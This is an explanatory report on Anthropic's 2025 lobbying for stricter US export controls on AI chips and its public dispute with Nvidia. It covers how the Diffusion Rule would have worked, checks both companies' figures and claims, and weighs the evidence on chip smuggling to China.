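# Anthropic's 2025 lobbying for tighter AI chip export controls and its dispute with Nvidia

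## The Diffusion Rule and the two companies

In 2025, the US companies Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly about who should be able to buy the chips that AI runs on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the US government to keep and tighten the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the Diffusion Rule), which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. Anthropic also wanted sales of advanced AI chips to China to stop. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips and has Anthropic as a customer, opposed the rule and accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Judging either company's case requires knowing how the rule would have changed existing US restrictions.

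### Export controls before 2025

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 Nvidia chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Running a model for millions of users takes still more. Chips are physical goods made by a handful of firms, so a government can count them and stop them at a border, which it cannot easily do with research papers. This makes them the obvious target for a government that wants to slow another country's AI.

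In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and directs him to do it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. Its duties include regulating exports of sensitive goods and enforcing the controls, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

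BIS controls exports mostly through licences. It specifies which items need a licence for which destinations, and exporters must apply before shipping. It also announces in advance how it is likely to decide. Applicants can expect to get a licence under a "presumption of approval", while a "presumption of denial" is in practice a refusal.

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, then expanded the controls in October 2023 and three more times in 2024, according to the law firm Covington (2025). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the aim was to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they would need for the most capable AI models, for both military and civilian use. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reports that BIS's military concerns were autonomous military systems, military intelligence,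 and the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

By the end of 2024 an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to some further countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. It also needed one to send them to a company anywhere else if that company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS generally presumed denial for China and Chinese-owned firms, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*. But a locally owned buyer in Malaysia or Brazil could order as many chips as Nvidia would sell it.

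BIS decides whether a chip counts as advanced using a score called total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations the chip can perform per second with the size of the numbers it works on. Chips that score 4,800 or more are subject to export controls, according to the text reproduced in the National Law Review. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as the common unit for counting compute, scores about 15,830, based on a calculation from the conversions in the CSIS analysis. Its successor, the H200, has more and faster memory and is also far above the threshold.

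Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers after the controls arrived, and Fortune (2025) described it as a watered-down product designed specifically to comply with them. Nvidia could ship the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company that this chip needed one too.

### How the rule would have worked

The old controls left a gap. If a company in a third country could buy chips without limit, some of them could end up in China. The Diffusion Rule was meant to close that route and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

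BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later as an "interim final rule", meaning it took legal effect at once while the public could still comment. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, or until 15 January 2026 for some of the data centre security requirements.

The Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but BIS relaxed this requirement according to which of three groups a country belonged to. The table follows the summary in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Perkins Coie.

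| Group | Countries | Large orders of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence, provided the buyer certifies that it will keep to the conditions |
| Tier 2 | Every country in neither of the other groups, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | Licence needed; BIS presumes approval until the country has used up its cap, then denies |
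| Tier 3 | China (with Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

Ownership mattered here too. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany would have counted as Chinese.

The tiers changed very little for buyers in China, who already faced a presumption of denial and would have still faced one under the rule. The rule also did not cover the H20, which remained under the performance threshold. The new burden fell on Tier 2, which included some countries that did not expect to be there. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members and vocal supporters of US security policy, missed Tier 1. CSIS reads the list as a judgement about which governments could be trusted to police re-exports as strictly as Washington does. A few Tier 2 countries would have gained, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia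 had previously needed a licence for any purchase and could have made small purchases without one under the rule.

Each Tier 2 country could import 790 million TPP of advanced chips, or about 49,900 H100s, under licence through 2027. This cap covered the whole period, so a country that used it all in 2025 would have had none left for 2026 or 2027. A government could double its cap by giving the US government certain assurances.

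BIS set the cap in processing performance, so the number of chips it allowed would have fallen with each new generation even if BIS had left the cap unchanged. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of the GB300s that followed.

A buyer could purchase up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) estimates to be worth roughly $40 million. These purchases did not count towards the country cap. The official reason, given in the exporter notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, was that such quantities are well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

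The threshold limited how much each buyer could receive in a year, though people often describe it as a limit on the size of an order. Under the text of BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the buyer is the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, and shipments from all sellers count toward the same yearly total. Splitting an order among subsidiaries or sellers would therefore not increase the buyer's allowance. To get past the limit without a licence, someone would have to use several companies with separate owners, use a false certificate, or take one year's full allowance in December and the next year's in January.

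The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable chips can run the model. BIS proposed to control the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to a company headquartered outside Tier 1 would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial. Companies from Tier 1 countries could have received the weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility that met set security standards.

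The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. No model at the time exceeded the threshold, which Perkins Coie put at about twice the training compute of the most advanced models.

American cloud companies could apply for a standing authorisation to put chips in a Tier 2 country without a licence for each shipment and without counting towards that country's cap. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three quarters in Tier 1 countries overall, and no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country.

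### Two orders from a Tier 2 buyer

A data-centre company in a Tier 2 country, with no Chinese parent and no purchases so far that year, could buy 1,500 H100s without BIS approval. At 15,830 TPP each, the chips total about 23.7 million TPP, which is under the threshold. The company must sign a certificate stating that it has not used up its yearly allowance and will not pass the chips to any prohibited user. The exporter must notify BIS before the shipment, because it exceeds 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days afterwards. The chips must go straight to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer could buy another 199 chips before the end of the year on the same terms.

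Now suppose the order is for 5,000 chips. The total is about 79 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold, so the exporter has to apply for a licence. If the country still has room under its cap, BIS presumes approval, and the order uses about a tenth of what the country may import under licence through 2027. If ten similar orders have already filled the cap, BIS refuses, so the outcome depends more on how early the buyer applies than on who it is.

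A company with bigger plans could instead apply to become a "national validated end user", a status that came with its own allowance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips under such an authorisation would not have counted against the national cap. The allowance was about 40,000 H100s per company per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. Applicants faced a review by four government departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy), demanding rules on physical and computer security, and detailed questions about any Chinese equipment in their supply chain. Applying would probably not have been worth the effort for a one-off order of 5,000 chips.

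### What each company had at stake

Nvidia sells the chips that the Diffusion Rule would have rationed. Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* that, when the rule came out, Nvidia had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work. Nvidia began objecting to the rule the same day. It earned 53 percent of its revenue outside the United States in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and treated the rule as a principal risk in its annual report, according to a summary by Game Industry Library.

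That 53 percent probably overstates the exposure. Nvidia later switched to counting sales by where its direct customers have their headquarters. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that, on that basis, American customers brought in $149.6 billion of the following year's $216 billion. China accounted for $19.7 billion, which leaves about $47 billion for the rest of the world, including Tier 1 allies. That is still a lot of revenue to subject to a licence requirement, and Nvidia had reason to expect the share to grow as other governments built their own data centres.

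China was a separate and older problem for Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that the country made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in February 2025, and that Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said sales there had halved since the controls began. Much of what remained depended on the H20. NVIDIA (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, out of total revenue of $44.1 billion, before the new licence requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter.

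These losses are real, but Nvidia has been able to afford them. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia would have earned more with the Chinese market open, but how much more is unknown.

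Unlike Nvidia, Anthropic doesn't sell chips. It buys or rents them in enormous numbers to train and run Claude, and it competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek that need them too. Controls that leave those rivals with fewer or older chips raise their costs and slow them down. Caps on Tier 2 countries would also have kept some chips from going abroad when, as Anthropic noted, supply was short, and an American buyer might expect to benefit from that.

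The rule would also have restricted Anthropic. Claude is a closed model, so the controls on weights would have applied once one of Anthropic's models passed 10^26 operations, and the limits on building abroad would have bound the cloud companies it rents from. Publicly fighting a major supplier is also risky. But these drawbacks are much smaller than Nvidia's loss of a market would be. Each company took the position you would expect from its financial interests, which is a reason to check both companies' claims but not to dismiss them.

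On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026.

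## Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic began making its case a week before BIS announced the Diffusion Rule. On 6 January 2025 the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) argued that the existing controls had slowed China, but that Chinese firms were using shell companies to get round them, setting up data centres in countries that could still import the best chips. They wanted data centres in those countries to get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts, which is roughly what the rule went on to require.

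Over the next eleven months Anthropic's requests changed as government policy did, but its reasoning stayed much the same.

### Why chips, and why now

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips.

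In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. His argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers use more compute to train them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He guessed that engineering improvements also cut the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold each year. But he argued that smarter models are so valuable to companies that they spend as much as before, or more, to train better ones. If that is right, DeepSeek's techniques make chips more valuable, because an American company with more chips can use the same techniques.

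Amodei thought V3 was impressive but roughly on trend, since it came close to American models seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also had substantial hardware, reportedly 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation. He guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. Some were H20s, which were still legal to sell to China. Others were H800s, an earlier model that the US banned in October 2023. In written answers to Congress after a June hearing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judged that DeepSeek had probably bought the H800s it used for V3 before that ban (Clark, 2025).

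Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China, but he doubted they could move a million, because $1 billion of trade can be hidden while $10 billion is very hard to hide.

Amodei then said that if China got millions of chips, both countries would have extremely capable AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, he thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one.

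Amodei offered that last step only as a possibility, and a lot depends on it. If AI does not speed up AI research very much, controls provide a delay, and their value depends on how the United States uses it. Amodei had also warned for years about the dangers of an AI race, and in February ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him how he reconciled this with export controls. He replied that the two weren't really opposed, and that what worried him was the United States and China being equally matched.

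### What Anthropic asked the government to do

On 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was gathering ideas for an AI Action Plan. It predicted that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. By this it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. On chips it asked the administration to consider four things:

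- **Control the H20**, which still needed no licence.
- **Require government-to-government agreements** before countries at high risk of chip smuggling could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The countries would have to align their export controls with those of the US, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
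- **Lower the no-licence threshold** of 1,700 H100s for buyers in Tier 2.
- **Increase funding for BIS** to enforce the controls.

Anthropic did not say how low the threshold should be, and proposed that the government's four-member End-User Review Committee set it. The following month, Anthropic warned in a blog post that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit, though the rule's yearly total for each parent company would have made that harder.

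Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, repeated three of the four requests. The fourth was no longer needed because the administration had just restricted the H20. Anthropic also suggested letting Tier 2 countries with good data-centre security and export controls move up a tier and buy more chips.

Anthropic's main addition was to ask the administration not to pause the rule or move its deadlines, even if officials planned to rewrite it. It argued that a delay would give Chinese firms time to stockpile chips and smuggle them through third countries.

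In its April comment, Anthropic also raised a concern that has little to do with China, which was that cheap energy and government money would draw AI data centres abroad. It pointed to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which began as American technologies, though Chinese firms now dominate both industries. Anthropic said chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build on a large scale both in the United States and overseas, so the rule's caps would keep construction at home. This argument would justify limits on Tier 2 countries even if nobody ever smuggled a chip. It is also the part of the case that best fits Anthropic's commercial interests.

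### The H20 and the H200

In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed itself and decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month. Anthropic welcomed most of the plan but asked the government to keep the H20 controls.

Anthropic objected to the H20 because of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The H20 is slow by the measure that US export rules use, and Anthropic conceded that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made chips with more raw computing power.

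A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A chip doing this often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so faster memory helps more than faster arithmetic. Memory speed matters even more for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and do better when they can write more. Developers also need fast text generation for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and is rewarded for the good ones. Anthropic made that argument in March, and in July it added that no chip made in China matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips of any kind.

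This is a good argument, although Huawei can get around the bandwidth problem by linking more chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips and has 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips. Slower chips matter less to a company that has plenty of them, so Anthropic's point about production matters more than its point about bandwidth.

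By December the dispute had shifted to the H200, a much stronger chip. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged the administration to refuse exports of H200-class chips from any manufacturer. He also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking machines, because a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would struggle to do the same with a whole production line. He recommended restricting Chinese companies' remote access to American compute and AI models, and agreeing with allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI.

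Chhabra told senators that China had added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the US added, and that it had a deep pool of talent and a far larger manufacturing base. He thought a country needs energy, talent and compute for the best AI, and China was meaningfully behind only in compute. That explains why Anthropic emphasized chips so heavily. It also means that the US would have little else to sustain its lead if chips turned out to matter less than Anthropic thinks.

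The administration moved to allow H200 sales anyway. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is much cruder than anything in Anthropic's filings.

### Checking the figures

Anthropic supported its case with a handful of numbers. Most have a real source, but several prove less than Anthropic suggested.

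Anthropic told the Commerce Department that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times those of countries using current ones. The figure comes from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a set of projections by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS assumed that the controls would stay at the same technical threshold and be "maximally effective". Anthropic mentioned only the first condition, and the second is hard to reconcile with its own account of widespread smuggling. CNAS also expected algorithms to keep improving, so that a country without new chips could still match frontier models two to three years later. The tenfold figure makes the effect sound more like exclusion than the delay CNAS predicted. That delay is still enough for Anthropic's argument if powerful AI does arrive by 2027 and the first country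 to get it gains a lasting advantage.

Anthropic also wrote that American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese labs had increased theirs threefold, and that the controls had "seemingly" caused the difference. The numbers are from the research group Epoch AI, which found growth of 4.8 times a year outside China and 2.9 times inside it. The higher figure covers every country except China, not just the United States.

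A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's best-fitting trend has Chinese growth slowing in October 2021, a year before the US first restricted AI chips. The controls may have kept growth low afterwards, but they can't have started the slowdown. The difference in growth rates also depends on the statistical method. At rates of 4.8 and 2.9 times a year, the gap in training compute would widen about 4.5-fold over three years. Another model Epoch AI tried gives rates of 4.3 and 3.5, and the gap would less than double over the same period.

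Anthropic calculated that Huawei's 910C does half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only 14 percent more than the Ascend chip Huawei launched in 2019. The arithmetic is right but may understate Nvidia's advantage, because Patel and colleagues, whom Anthropic cited, found that Huawei's complete system needs 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's. But the same analysts wrote that this is "not a limiting factor in China", which has electricity to spare. Chhabra made a similar point about Chinese electricity in December. Efficiency per watt therefore reflects Huawei's engineering but is a poor guide to how much compute China can have.

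In its April comment, Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies need twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for less efficient use of data. Anthropic's blog post the next day shortened this to "2-4x more power", which most readers would take to mean electricity.

The post also attributed the extra need to chip restrictions. Liang called the chip embargo his main constraint, but in the quotation he does not blame it for the inefficiency. A slower chip takes longer to do a calculation but does not make the calculation bigger. A chip shortage could still do some harm indirectly, by limiting how many experiments researchers can run.

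**Stockpiling.** Anthropic based its argument against a pause on a claim that Chinese firms had "engaged in aggressive stockpiling" ahead of the Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline. As evidence, it cited a 46 percent rise in China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 and $16 billion of orders for H20 chips before the US restricted them in April. The rule covered neither the equipment nor the H20. The H20 orders may also have been partly ordinary demand, since a Reuters headline in Anthropic's footnotes links a jump in orders to Chinese firms adopting DeepSeek's models. The figures do suggest that Chinese companies buy early when they expect a ban, so purchases to beat the May deadline are plausible, though Anthropic gave no example of one.

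Anthropic's arguments about DeepSeek are also in some tension. In January Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals, so its success did not show that controls had failed. By April Anthropic was presenting DeepSeek as proof that controls work, because chips were its main constraint. Both can be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for what came next. In that case, V3 and R1 are not evidence either way, and the controls should be judged by what Chinese developers achieved afterwards.

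### Where China stood in 2026

China is still a long way behind on chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony in June, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who supports strict controls, judged that the H200 was far beyond anything China could make at scale. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up for a shortage of compute in the short term. As Anthropic had predicted in July 2025, they saw no sign that the sales were weakening China's drive to build its own chips.

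The gap is harder to quantify. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American firms' output was probably larger "by two orders of magnitude". The second figure can only be right if it excludes the chips that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had supplied enough silicon for 800,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025, and a hundred times that total would be 185 million American chips.

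A rough comparison still favours Anthropic's argument. By the specifications in Anthropic's April comment, 1.05 million 910Cs have about as much computing power as 830,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Huawei has presumably made more chips since 2025, but Broadcom is only one of several American suppliers.

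The gap in models is much smaller. The table gives several estimates, some of which compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Comparison | Period | Estimated lag |
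|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and US models (Amodei) | January 2025 | 7–10 months |
| Chinese and US models, overall capability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, overall capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
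| Open and closed models, private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different methods, so small differences between them don't mean much. Together they put China between four and ten months behind, about where Amodei had put DeepSeek in January 2025. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index has the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart.

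Supporters of the controls had expected the gap to grow. CNAS (2025) wrote that it should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. An article in Lawfare argued that three years of chip controls had opened no durable gap and that the gap had narrowed.

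Anthropic has some good answers to this objection. The government never applied the policy Anthropic asked for. It dropped the Diffusion Rule, allowed H20 exports again, and then allowed the H200. Chhabra also accused Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. This lets them benefit from American compute without owning the chips. Open models also appear several months further behind on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to, so public scores probably understate the gap.

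Chhabra responded by asking where the United States would be without the controls. Nobody can measure that, but Chinese executives think the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen's Senate testimony, quotes a vice-president at the cloud business of the Chinese technology company Tencent, who called limited chips and compute "the most severe problem". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is sceptical of the policy but accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute. It argues that the companies have adapted by using their compute more efficiently.

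The controls do leave China with less compute, as Anthropic argued, but its prediction that Chinese models would therefore fall further and further behind has not come true so far. Amodei's main prediction was about systems in 2026 and 2027 that would need millions of chips, and it could still prove right. If the lag stays at four to ten months, though, the controls will have given the United States a head start of less than a year, which would be decisive only if AI speeds up its own development as much as Amodei thinks it might.

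## Nvidia's case and the evidence on smuggling

On 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, wrote on the company's blog that the rule was "misguided" and would do nothing for US security. Nvidia had a reasonable argument, since the rule changed little for buyers in China and would have worked mostly by restricting customers in other countries. If hardly any of those customers were passing chips on to China, the rule would have reduced Nvidia's sales and annoyed friendly governments for little security benefit. Much of the dispute with Anthropic therefore depends on how much smuggling there was.

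### Huawei and the researchers

Huang made a broader case in a meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee that spring. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that American chipmakers were being pushed out of China and that the rule would force them to "retreat from the rest of the world". He warned that Huawei was already building AI data centres in third countries as part of the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure abroad.

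This could do serious harm over time. Engineers who use Huawei's chips write software for those chips, which makes switching back expensive, and the sales help fund Huawei's next chip. But "retreat" was an exaggeration, because Nvidia could still have sold to Tier 1 countries without a cap and to Tier 2 countries up to their caps. Huawei was also struggling to make enough chips for China, so it had few to export in 2025.

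Nvidia also argued that China has the people to succeed despite export controls. Its spokesperson said China has "half of the world's AI researchers". The closest published figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there. Nvidia's figure therefore roughly matches the share of top researchers who come from China but overstates the share who work there.

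Anthropic doesn't dispute that China has AI talent, which Chhabra also described to the Senate. It disagrees with Nvidia about whether talented people with fewer chips can keep up. Nvidia's arguments are also in tension. If Huawei's chips are good enough to take Nvidia's customers, controls can't hold China back much, but if they aren't, few customers will leave. Nvidia can answer that controls make Huawei improve faster. That may be true, although allowing H200 sales has not visibly weakened China's effort to replace American chips.

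### An argument about motives

On 30 April 2025, the day after it filed its comment with the Commerce Department, Anthropic repeated its main points in a blog post. It wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia responded the next day that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way. Its statement also referred to trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", which Nolan took as an accusation that Anthropic was using policy to undermine competition. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any single company's interest, and that shell companies and smuggling were a well-documented problem.

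At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June, Huang told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and claimed Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this and pointed out that he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. Amodei later called Huang's claim an "outrageous lie".

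In October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the company they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about the dangers of AI, and he was complaining about state AI laws and their effect on startups, not about chips. But he also accused Anthropic of hiring staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", which included the Diffusion Rule.

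Amodei responded with a blog post about Anthropic's work with the administration, which included a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. He argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because it sells to them. He also noted that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Giving up that revenue is some evidence of sincerity, though a company might also refuse to supply its rivals for purely commercial reasons.

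Chip controls would be an odd way for Anthropic to capture the American market. They mainly hurt Chinese developers, and Anthropic would share any benefit from keeping scarce chips at home with OpenAI and Google. Nvidia has a more direct interest, because it loses sales when the government tightens controls and gets paid for a chip whether or not the buyer later smuggles it.

Despite the dispute, Nvidia agreed on 18 November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia chips, and to contracting for up to a gigawatt more. Some of Nvidia's money would therefore probably come back to it as chip sales. The deal didn't soften Anthropic's position on export controls, and two weeks later Chhabra was urging the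 Senate to block exports of the H200.

### Baby bumps and lobsters

Both of Anthropic's anecdotes describe real events. Liu reports in *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* that Chinese customs officers stopped a woman in 2022 as she crossed from Macau to Zhuhai in mainland China. She told them she was five months pregnant, but her belly looked too big for that and she was walking too easily. They found 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a false belly. The processors appeared to be from Intel's Alder Lake range, which people buy for gaming PCs.

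The lobster case dates from 28 April 2023. Hong Kong Customs (2023) reported stopping a car at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The driver had declared the car empty, but the boot held about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards". Customs valued the goods at about HK$600,000 ($76,500) in total.

The smuggled cards were Nvidia graphics cards, not AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* reports that they were identified from the official photograph as the Quadro K2200, an entry-level card from 2014. Its 640 processing cores would give it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 45, while export controls begin at 4,800. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* puts the price at about $160 a card, so all 70 cost less than half as much as one H100.

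In both cases, the smugglers were more likely avoiding tax than US export controls. Hong Kong has no sales tax, while the mainland charges up to 13 percent, and Macau offers a similar saving. Chinese customs officers made the seizures, and they have no reason to keep American technology out of China on Washington's behalf. The offence in Hong Kong was carrying undeclared cargo.

Combs, in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, followed Anthropic's footnotes within a week and concluded that neither the lobster haul nor the baby-bump haul was nearly powerful enough to compare with AI hardware. The two cases are therefore not evidence about AI chips, and Anthropic was wrong to present them as ways "to circumvent export controls". Nvidia was wrong to call them tall tales, because both happened and a desktop processor is neither large nor heavy.

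### The Korean and Singaporean cases

Anthropic's comment also cited two bigger cases. In the first, a "major smuggling operation" sent 53,000 "banned American chips" worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. Those chips were worth about $226 each, while Anthropic's own estimate of $40 million for 1,700 H100s works out to about $23,500 each, roughly 100 times as much.

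*Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, the Tom's Hardware article cited in Anthropic's footnote, describes chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones and were restricted because of their possible use in weapons. Korean customs called them communications chips. The scheme also began more than two years before the United States first restricted AI chips.

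Even the $12 million figure looks too high. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) values the 53,000 chips at 11.8 billion won, or about $8.8 million at the article's exchange rate. Even with another 43,000 chips the smugglers sent that needed no special permit, the total was only about $10.4 million.

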